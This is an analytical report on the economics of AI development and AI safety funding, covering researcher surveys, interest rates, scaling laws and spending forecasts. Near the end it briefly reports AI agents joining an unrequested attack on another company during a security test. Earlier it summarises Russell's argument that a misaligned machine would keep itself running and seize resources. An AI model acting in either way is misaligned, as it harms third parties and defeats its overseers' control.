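All these calculations depend on an estimate of the risk, which nobody can check against past events. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but he used 1% to be cautious. AI experts are not necessarily good at predicting the technology's long-term effects, and Shulman and Thornley noted that small changes in the wording of an earlier survey had changed the answers by implausibly large amounts. They called the AI estimates the most speculative of the three they used. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, removing it would be worth $10,000 a person, and in Jones's main case the best amount to spend would be zero, even without correcting the model.

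A young field may also be unable to use the money well. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used one per cent of US output as a ceiling on spending to train a single AI system. That share is about $280 billion a year. At $600,000 per researcher, the highest cost in McAleese's estimates of company spending, it would pay for about 470,000 people. NASA and its contractors employed 411,000 at their peak, and the most generous estimates of the number of AI researchers worldwide start at about 100,000.

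Large projects have grown quickly in the past. NASA and its contractors employed 40,700 people in 1960 and ten times as many in 1965. The Manhattan Project spent $24,000 in September 1942 and $111 million in August 1944. But NASA hired companies that already made aircraft and electronics, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building or running factories. AI safety needed researchers and was already short of experienced people to train them. Computing power is easier to buy, though few safety projects in 2022 could have used billions of dollars' worth.

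Some ways of reducing the risk from AI need few researchers. An AI company could delay a profitable system until it was confident the system was safe, and the lost income would be part of the cost of safety. Most of the 4% of output that Americans gave up during the pandemic was likewise activity that did not take place. A country could therefore give up 1% of its output to reduce the risk without finding hundreds of thousands of researchers, but it would have to accept slower progress in AI.

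Research alone would cost much less. Employing 3,000 researchers at $300,000 to $600,000 each would cost $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year, close to what Shulman and Thornley allowed. The field would have to grow to between seven and eight times its 2022 size, a smaller increase than NASA and its contractors managed in five years.

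## Why little was invested in building AGI before 2023

The largest technology companies could have paid for far more AGI research than they did. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was $283 billion, and OpenAI's budget for the whole year equaled about 17 hours of it. Alphabet also spent $59 billion that year, or 47 times DeepMind's expenses, on buying back its own shares, which companies do when they have more money than they want to invest.

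Large companies were willing to fund other speculative projects. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, about 25 times OpenAI's budget. Universities and start-ups could not pay for large training runs themselves and had to persuade someone else to. Large companies had the money, but AGI looked to them like a poor use of it.

### Most AI researchers thought AGI was decades away

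A distant payoff is worth little today, and a company that starts too early may pay for methods that become obsolete before they earn anything. The best evidence of what researchers expected comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The survey ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

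The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Some respondents estimated how likely it was to be feasible by certain years, and others estimated when that likelihood would reach certain levels. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2059, later corrected to 2060.

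The table shows how the answers changed between rounds. The second question was when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The gap of a century between the two 2022 answers shows how much depends on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) could not explain this gap. They also found that in 2023, people asked for the probability by a given year put the date with a 50%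 chance 34 years away, while those asked for the year matching a given probability put it 17 years away. The exact dates are therefore unreliable, but before 2023 the typical answer was always decades away.

Survey respondents had long expected human-level machine intelligence to be decades away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) cites a 1973 survey in which most respondents thought it would take at least 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050, which is earlier than in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. But according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and people who attended such conferences tended to expect it sooner.

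Long timelines are only part of the explanation. The 2022 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2029. A company that kept 1% of world output would earn about $1 trillion a year, and a 10% chance of that income is worth about $100 billion for each year it lasts. DeepMind and OpenAI together spent $1.8 billion in 2022. Investors who accepted the forecast must have doubted that more money would bring AGI sooner, or that they would keep much of the gain.

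The timing does not fit well either. Our World in Data shows corporate investment in AI rising especially fast from 2018, but the even-odds date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that people surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The large change came in autumn 2023, after spending had begun to surge. Researchers and investors were probably reacting to the same new systems.

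### What interest rates implied

Interest rates may show what people with money at stake believe about AI, which surveys of researchers do not. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH*, which argues that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information.

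People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be dead. If many people saved less, lenders would be scarcer and borrowers would have to pay more. Transformative AI would therefore raise interest rates whether it made everyone rich or killed them. Economists express the relationship as

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, economic growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

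Actual rates were far below that. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power to save for half a century.

To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI might arrive in any year. If it arrived, there was a 15% chance of human extinction, and otherwise the economy grew by 30% a year. The table shows how much different forecasts would raise the 30-year real interest rate.

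| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The assumed chance of extinction hardly matters. Moving it from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The argument is convincing against the bottom two rows, since real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5%, but it is much weaker against the top two. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points too high. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues answered that the predicted change matters more than the level, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been if investors had ignored AI. The real rate also rose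 by two points during 2022, which they attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

The researchers' forecasts fall in the uncertain middle range. If their probability rose evenly from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2060, it would be just under 30% in 2043, enough to raise the rate by between one and three points. Investors may have been more sceptical than AI researchers, but the evidence for this is not strong.

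### Were the markets wrong?

Chow and colleagues accepted that markets might be underestimating AI. If so, they wrote, investors were missing out on about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, and a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would reduce their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run would account for roughly half of that loss. Such a large opportunity should attract investors, whose trades would then correct the price.

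One critic replied that nobody can get rich from this bet. It ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or living in a world so wealthy that the money hardly matters. Someone who expected AGI soon would do better to spend more now, but no single person spends enough to move interest rates. This objection is strongest if AGI arrives suddenly. If investors realise years in advance that it is coming, rates will rise while money is still useful, so the bet will pay off.

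Few investors seem to have considered AGI at all. One participant in the debate estimated that those who invested on the belief that AGI would arrive by the 2030s controlled less than $1 trillion in total, and noted that financial analysts almost never discussed it. Even when such a small group is right, it can take years to gain enough money to change prices.

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that share prices are a poor measure of optimism about AI, though a more obvious one. High share prices could not reveal a fear of extinction, and even good AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. But a reader pointed out that professional traders are paid to compare companies, while nobody is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and advise clients to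 spend their savings.

Other critics doubted that people would save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that this depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth only meant more of today's goods, people would have little reason to save for the future. But if it brought something new, such as a drug that added decades to life, they might save to afford it.

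Studies of individuals give some support to the idea that fear of death reduces saving and investment. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people faced a known personal risk, and a disputed risk to all of humanity may change behaviour less.

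Later tests have not supported the simple version of the theory. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner, which is when the theory predicts a rise.

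In the standard model, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, is less likely. It would be odd for them to conclude either from good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, for example that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of their income, or makes government debt safer by improving public finances, but they cannot tell from their data which is right.

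*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical release of a closed model, but rose by about as much around the release of an open one, which anyone can download and run. When both kinds are included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Markets apparently react to AI, but bond yields do not yet clearly show when investors expect AGI.

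Real interest rates also stayed low while spending on AI began to rise. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives a 30-year real rate of 1.6% on 10 May 2023, the same as at the end of 2022. A few companies can greatly increase their spending even if the bond market does not expect AGI. Low rates should have encouraged AGI research before 2022, because they made it cheap to borrow for projects that would take decades to pay off.

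### AGI's poor reputation

AI had twice disappointed its funders. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for a British research council, and the government then cut support for AI at most universities. American funding also shrank in the 1970s. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but the market for the computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Historians call the periods after these failures AI winters.

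Many researchers learned to promise less. They worked on narrow problems such as speech recognition and often avoided the term "artificial intelligence". An investor who asked experts about an AGI start-up was therefore likely to hear that serious researchers did not work on AGI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has recalled that people who talked about general AI risked being thought eccentric or even deluded. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that many people thought its founders were insane when they announced in 2015 that they would work on AGI. Founders have some reason to exaggerate how much others doubted them, but the expert surveys suggest their views were unusual.

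The stigma was fading well before ChatGPT. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 2020 Baum and his colleagues had found 72 active AGI projects. Stigma therefore probably explains the low spending around 2010 better than the low spending in 2022. After ChatGPT, investors could also avoid the stigma, because they could fund a popular chatbot without believing in AGI.

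### The slump of 2022

The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology companies' shares, fell by about a third in 2022 as central banks raised interest rates to control inflation. Higher rates reduce the value of projects with distant payoffs the most. A payment of $100 due in 30 years was worth about $113 at the 30-year real rate of −0.4% from the start of 2022, but about $62 at the 1.6% rate from the end of the year.

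This helps to explain why AI investment fell between 2021 and 2022, but not why AGI companies had received so little in 2021, when interest rates were low and AI investment was at a record high. Investment in AGI companies then surged in 2023, even though the US central bank kept raising rates until July. Investors favored companies that could build something like ChatGPT, while the slump continued for most other AI companies. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 figures, private investment in AI other than generative AI fell from about $100 billion in 2022 to about $71 billion in 2023, while generative AI's share of all private AI investment rose from about 3% to 26%.

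### Evidence that more computing buys better models

Before 2020 a company that spent ten times as much on training a model had little idea what it would get. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI supplied a rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. They measured a model's loss, which is high when it predicts the next word badly. When the size of the model and the amount of text grew along with computing power, the loss followed a simple formula:

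L = (C₀ / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The improvement is modest, but it was regular over a very wide range of computing power. A developer could train small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

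The rule was still changing in March 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published results from more than 400 models showing that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on over four times as much text. It took about as much computing to train but performed better on most tests.

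These results made large training runs less risky, but nobody could calculate from the formula whether an 11% fall in loss would let a model write usable code or hold a conversation, let alone whether people would pay for it. Machine learning researchers already thought computing mattered a great deal. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent thought AI would have made 60% less progress over the previous decade if the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, but only 35% less if the field's funding had been halved. Yet respondents still thought AGI had only an even chance of arriving by about 2060.

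People close to the research acted sooner. Kaplan and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. But in 2022, two years after the first scaling paper, about $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised came from FTX, whose founder was an effective altruist already interested in AI risk, and ordinary investors contributed much less. The scaling laws were not enough to start the later surge in investment, though they were probably necessary for it, since few companies would spend billions on a training run without some idea of the result.

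### Products that earned little

OpenAI reportedly earned about 5 cents in 2022 for every dollar it spent, and DeepMind's only large customer was its own parent company. Other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose which advertisements to show, made plenty of money, so a company with spare engineers could get a quicker and more certain return by assigning them to those systems than to AGI research.

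Rivals could also copy what a company's researchers discovered. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models. OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, so Google had paid for research that helped a competitor. Economists expect companies to spend too little on research when others can use the results for free.

Investors had few ways to bet on AGI. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI was purely a non-profit until 2019, so it depended on donations. The commercial arm it created that year capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their investment. Such a cap matters to someone betting on a small chance of an enormous return, though few investors would normally worry about it.

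ChatGPT removed most of the doubt about demand. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. That month Microsoft announced another investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, or about 18 times OpenAI's 2022 budget. According to the press report that Taylor cited later in 2023, OpenAI was earning $80 million a month, nearly three times its revenue for the whole of 2022.

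ChatGPT did not cause all of this, since the press had reported talks between Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2022, before the chatbot's public release. Microsoft already worked closely with OpenAI, so it had better information about the technology than most investors. For everyone else, ChatGPT was the first clear sign that better models would attract a mass market.

Of the five explanations, uncertainty about returns best fits a rise that began within months. Companies did not need to revise their views on when AGI would arrive, and Google had a reason to act even if it thought AGI was impossible, because people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine. Copying cannot have been the main obstacle. In March 2023, OpenAI published very little about how it built GPT-4, and Portfolio reports that leading AI companies have published less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses for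 its surveys. Competitors still produced similar models, but investment rose anyway.

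## Why AI safety received less than AI development

A company can sell improvements to its AI system, but it can earn little from making a worldwide catastrophe less likely, because everyone is safer whether or not they pay. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good and expect companies to supply too little of it. Governments and donors pay for many public goods, but few were paying for AI safety in 2022.

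### What a company gains by preventing a catastrophe

Suppose an accident with an advanced AI system would do $2 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company that built it, which is worth $20 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it bears only 1% of the damage. A safety project costing $100 million would lower the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce the world's expected losses by $2 billion, 20 times the project's cost, but the company's by only $20 million, so the company would lose $80 million by paying for it. A company that captures 1% of the benefit and cares only about profit will pay for safety only if the world gains at least 100 times the cost.

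Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI, made the same point about the limit on a company's losses in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They expected companies to give too little weight to the very worst outcomes, and noted that some of the harm might fall on future generations, who cannot sue a company or stop buying from it.

Now suppose the accident would bankrupt ten companies of this size, whichever of them caused it. The project is worth $20 million to each, so if they split the cost, each would pay $10 million and come out ahead. But a company that refuses to pay while the other nine fund the project still gets the full $20 million benefit. Each company would therefore prefer the others to pay, and the project may never start.

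Safety work also uses engineers and computers that could have produced a better product sooner, and testing can delay a release. If a $100 million safety project delays a release by a month, and the company loses $50 million of business to rivals as a result, the project's full cost is $150 million. Askell and colleagues described how this could lead to a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to get ahead and the others cut theirs to catch up, which leaves them in much the same positions as before but with more dangerous systems.

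They did not think this was inevitable, because it depends on a large reward for being first. In many industries, companies that arrive later do better because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market. Drug companies also gain from speed, but regulators and courts make them pay for unsafe products. In 2019, there were few such rules for AI.

AGI research had some of the same problems before 2023, since it earned little and rivals could copy it. But investors could hope that AGI would eventually make money, whereas hardly anyone expected to profit from preventing a catastrophe.

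### The safety that customers pay for

Some safety work is profitable. A business that puts a chatbot on its website wants it to follow instructions, avoid insulting people and describe refund policies accurately. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most useful techniques in commercial AI. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this technique to make ChatGPT.

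Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much safety the market would supply when one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / N<sup>β</sup>

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, N is the amount of safety training data, and β sets how quickly extra data reduces those costs. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves them.

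The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers. Tsoy found that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit, because they compete with each other. The provider may spend too little, because the fee brings it only part of the benefit. If bargaining gave it half the benefit, it would spend no more than $50 to create $100 worth of safety.

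His model covers toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which more data and training can reduce. It leaves out catastrophic risks. If a provider underinvests in preventing failures that its customers notice, it has even less reason to study whether a future system might deceive its developers, because customers could not tell which company had done that research well. Customers are even less likely to pay for research on government policy, or for a company's decision to delay a product.

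Companies may also invest in safety to avoid costly regulation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that this gives them some profit motive to invest in safety, but warns that fierce competition may distort that motive.

These incentives help explain why counts of safety research were so much larger under broad definitions than under narrow ones. Companies had much more reason to pay for reliable models that followed instructions than for work that would matter only in a catastrophe.

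The public-good argument does not explain why governments spent so little. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, described earlier, suggests that the United States would gain more than it spent even if it ignored the benefits to other countries. The argument also does not explain why donors, who were not seeking a profit, gave so little. Both shortfalls have more to do with the field itself and what people thought of it.

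### A field inside a small movement

When a reader asked Hilton in August 2022 why AI safety had only 300 people, he pointed to his strict definition and the small size of the effective altruism movement, both described earlier. He also said that AI safety had once been so neglected that anyone who started an organisation in the field was likely to be an effective altruist, so people saw the organisation as part of the movement. The number of effective altruists then limited the size of the field, and Hilton thought that asking why the field was so small was much like asking why there were so few effective altruists. He added that the movement had grown far larger and more influential than he would have expected in 2012.

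This explains where the 300 came from better than it explains why other people didn't work on AI safety. Hilton's comparison with pandemics partly explains the latter. Much of the policy work on ordinary pandemics also reduces the risk of the very worst ones, so people outside the movement were already helping to reduce that risk. Hilton thought work on everyday AI problems did less to reduce existential risk from AI, though Leech, as described earlier, thought it did more than Hilton believed.

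The other limit was the shortage of mentors. Hilton was unsure how much time the 300 should spend training others. If, for example, 50 of them could each train two newcomers over two years, the field would gain 50 trained people a year, however much money donors offered.

### Talent or money

People working on AI safety disagreed about whether the field was short of talent or money. 80,000 Hours argued that talent was scarcer, because donors can provide money quickly but researchers take years to train. Others replied that effective altruism had plenty of able people and that more money would pay to train them.

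SERI MATS, the training programme mentioned earlier, received 460 applications for summer 2023 and accepted about 60. It cost less than $1 million, or under $17,000 per participant. At that price, accepting the other 400 would have cost less than $7 million, under a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022. So a shortage of applicants or money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. But if each mentor could take five people, accepting all 400 would have required 80 more mentors from a field with about 300 technical researchers. Some of the 400 may also not have been ready for research.

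A shortage of talent can easily look like a shortage of funding, and vice versa. If donors see few promising projects, they hold on to their money, and researchers conclude that funding is scarce. An organisation that cannot find an experienced engineer for $100,000 a year may complain of a lack of talent when it could hire one for $300,000. And if nobody funds training one year, the field will be short of researchers several years later. Success rates for grant applications do not show which is scarcer. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, and the difference could come from the quality of the proposals or from the money available.

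One way to test whether AI safety was short of people or money is to ask an organisation whether it would rather have one more good researcher or the money for that person's salary. If it chooses the money, it must expect to find someone else to hire. Most organisations would probably choose the money over a beginner, but choose the researcher if that person could lead a team. The shortage of experienced people was therefore probably a bigger constraint than money for most of 2022, while donors' plans were growing quickly. Money became a more serious problem after FTX collapsed in November.

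### Doubts about the work

Many people who could have worked on AI safety or funded it doubted the whole project. Their most basic objection was that the risk was speculative. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at zero. A year later, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. Of those who responded, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 10.7% answered "almost entirely".

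High estimates of the risk could also put people off. One of Hilton's readers thought a figure well above 50% was too high to take seriously as a rational prediction, and another replied that two researchers in the field put the risk at around 80%. A third, who had discussed existential risk with British students aged 16 to 18 and with others, said many did not believe they could be motivated to work on the problem, partly because it felt abstract.

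The usual reply is that even an unlikely risk can deserve attention. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. In the same 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But these are opinions about something that has never happened, so they could do little to persuade a determined sceptic.

Others accepted the risk but thought it was too early to work on it. AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with a goal that does not quite match human values will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, and may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. 82% of respondents called this problem at least moderately important, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 40%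 thought it less valuable.

The case for waiting to do safety research is reasonable, because researchers could not test their methods on an AGI in 2022 and a solution for the wrong kind of system would be wasted. But a field needs years to train people, and the survey respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2029. If that happened, research that started in the 2030s would be too late.

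The same doubt affected policy work. One reader, who was trying to influence US guidance for AI companies, worried that Hilton's pessimism about policy made policy advocates look as if they didn't know what they were doing, and said that some funders were similarly dismissive. One database already listed more than 250 proposals, and governments were writing policies whether or not any of those proposals would work.

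Another objection was that the harm AI already does to identifiable people mattered more. Askell and colleagues mention biased decisions about credit and criminal justice, facial recognition that threatens privacy, and new kinds of driving risk. Compared with these, worrying about extinction can look like a distraction from victims who need help now. Defenders of AI safety answer that society can afford to address both, and that measures such as outside audits and clear legal liability would help with both. There is enough money for both, but anyone who chose to work full-time on algorithmic bias for this reason was not available to work on catastrophic risk.

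Finally, some people feared that safety research would speed up AI development. The reader who raised this with Hilton said it made them hesitate to switch to AI safety work. Besides robustness and interpretability, the reader mentioned AI forecasting, which might attract investment by creating excitement. The reader also said that Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, had similar concerns.

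One objection to AI safety research was that it could speed up AI development. A strong reply was that AI companies were racing ahead regardless, which would make the field's own contribution to progress relatively small. But the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that the contribution was significant. A small group of researchers, some of them worried about safety, developed the technique, which helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT set off the surge of investment in AI. Some safety research carries less of this risk. For example, a study of how to inspect AI companies is unlikely to make a model more powerful. The objection is therefore a better reason to choose projects carefully than to avoid the field.

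### What researchers said they wanted

Despite these doubts, most AI researchers said that society should prioritize safety research more. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 69% chose "more" or "much more", compared with 49% in 2016. The increase came entirely from "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%, while "more" stayed at 35%. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already found a similar majority, though it used a different definition of AI safety and reported 47% for 2016.

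| Survey | Share who wanted more priority for AI safety |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 49% |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published 2021 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 69% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 70% |

The share hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Researchers seem to have changed their minds earlier, but the different definitions make it hard to say when.

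These answers are weaker evidence of support for the dedicated field than they appear. The 2022 survey's definition included research on existential risks, work to make algorithms easier to understand, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Someone who thought extinction was impossible could still want more of the last two.

The question also asked what society should do, not whether respondents would change jobs or give up part of their own funding. A researcher, like the ten companies in the example above, can sincerely want more safety work and still hope that someone else will do it.

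### Which causes had weakened by 2026

By 2026 it was much harder to dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI as the worry of a small group. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The attack was an example of AI systems doing serious harm that nobody had asked for, though it did not show that AI could cause extinction. In September the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the arguments to general readers, after an Anthropic safety researcher publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade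 at more than 10%.

AI researchers had also become more worried. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power. The median for the same outcome in the 2022 survey was 5%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the later survey replied, so worried researchers may be over-represented. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

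The argument that it was too early for safety research had also become much weaker, since researchers could now study agents that misbehaved. AI developers still used a version of it, but to justify continuing to build AI rather than to postpone safety research. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes their claim that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it first.

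The field also depended less on effective altruism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers, and on people from governments and civil society. The shortage of mentors was probably less severe, because people who had joined in 2022 now had four years' experience. People with ten years' experience were still scarce, because few people worked in the field in 2016.

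There is less reason to think the other two doubts had weakened. Wider use of AI gave people who cared about present harms more to work on. As AI companies sold more to businesses, they benefited more from research that made their models more reliable, so that research was more likely to speed up deployment.

The economic causes were largely unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several of the problems that Askell and her colleagues had described seven years earlier. Many harms fall on third parties, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The law is still unclear about who must pay when harm is hard to trace to one design decision or one company.

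*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that start-ups are fighting to survive, which probably makes them even less careful about rare disasters. It suggests that governments could require AI companies to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then insist on minimum safety measures, because they would have to pay for the damage and would gain nothing from releasing a model early.

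In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that the companies exaggerate how much they face a pure coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own. He is right that competition does not force a company to continue, and a company that stopped would not cause the accident itself. But in the example of the ten companies, it would still go bankrupt if one of the other nine caused it.

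## Forecasts of spending on AI development, and what was spent

Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers predicted how much companies would spend on developing AI. Most of them forecast the cost of the largest training run, the single large computation that produces a model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2050 is about 2,000 times as high as the one a panel of experienced forecasters made in 2022.

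### Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025

Cotra's forecast was part of a model that estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. The estimate depended on how much computing the training would take, how quickly computing got cheaper and training methods got more efficient, and how much a developer would spend. Hadshar, who later compared Cotra's figures with the panel's, quotes the reasoning behind both.

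Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and she guessed some companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unreleased models. To reach $1 billion, the cost would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought several companies were excited enough about neural networks to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run, even if it led only to promising research or a modest commercial gain.

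For later years, Cotra asked what a company would pay for a training run that might produce transformative AI. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Cotra thought a company like these, worth close to $1 trillion, could also borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. It could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by 2040. That budget would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller trial runs, so she expected the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, which left about $100 billion for the final run.

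An increase from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra described the doubling time as about two years and used 2.5 years in her model. She assumed that the cost of a training run would outpace the economy until it reached 1% of the largest country's output, a ceiling she based on the total costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. After that, it would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

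### The superforecasters' $35 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams and wrote down their arguments. Among other things, they forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

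The superforecasters' median forecast of the cost was $35 million for 2024 and about $300 million for 2050, which implies that the cost would double every 8.4 years. Participants also gave a figure that they thought the true cost had a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median of these was $70 million for 2024.

Those who expected low spending gave several reasons:

- The cost of the largest runs seemed stuck at around $10 million. One team put AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about the same cost.
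- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and "the days of 'easy money'" might be over.
- Cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, and might even reduce costs after 2030.
- Developers were running short of text. Because of the Chinchilla results described earlier, one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than that model.
- Runs longer than a few months seemed unwise, which limited how much a developer could spend on one.

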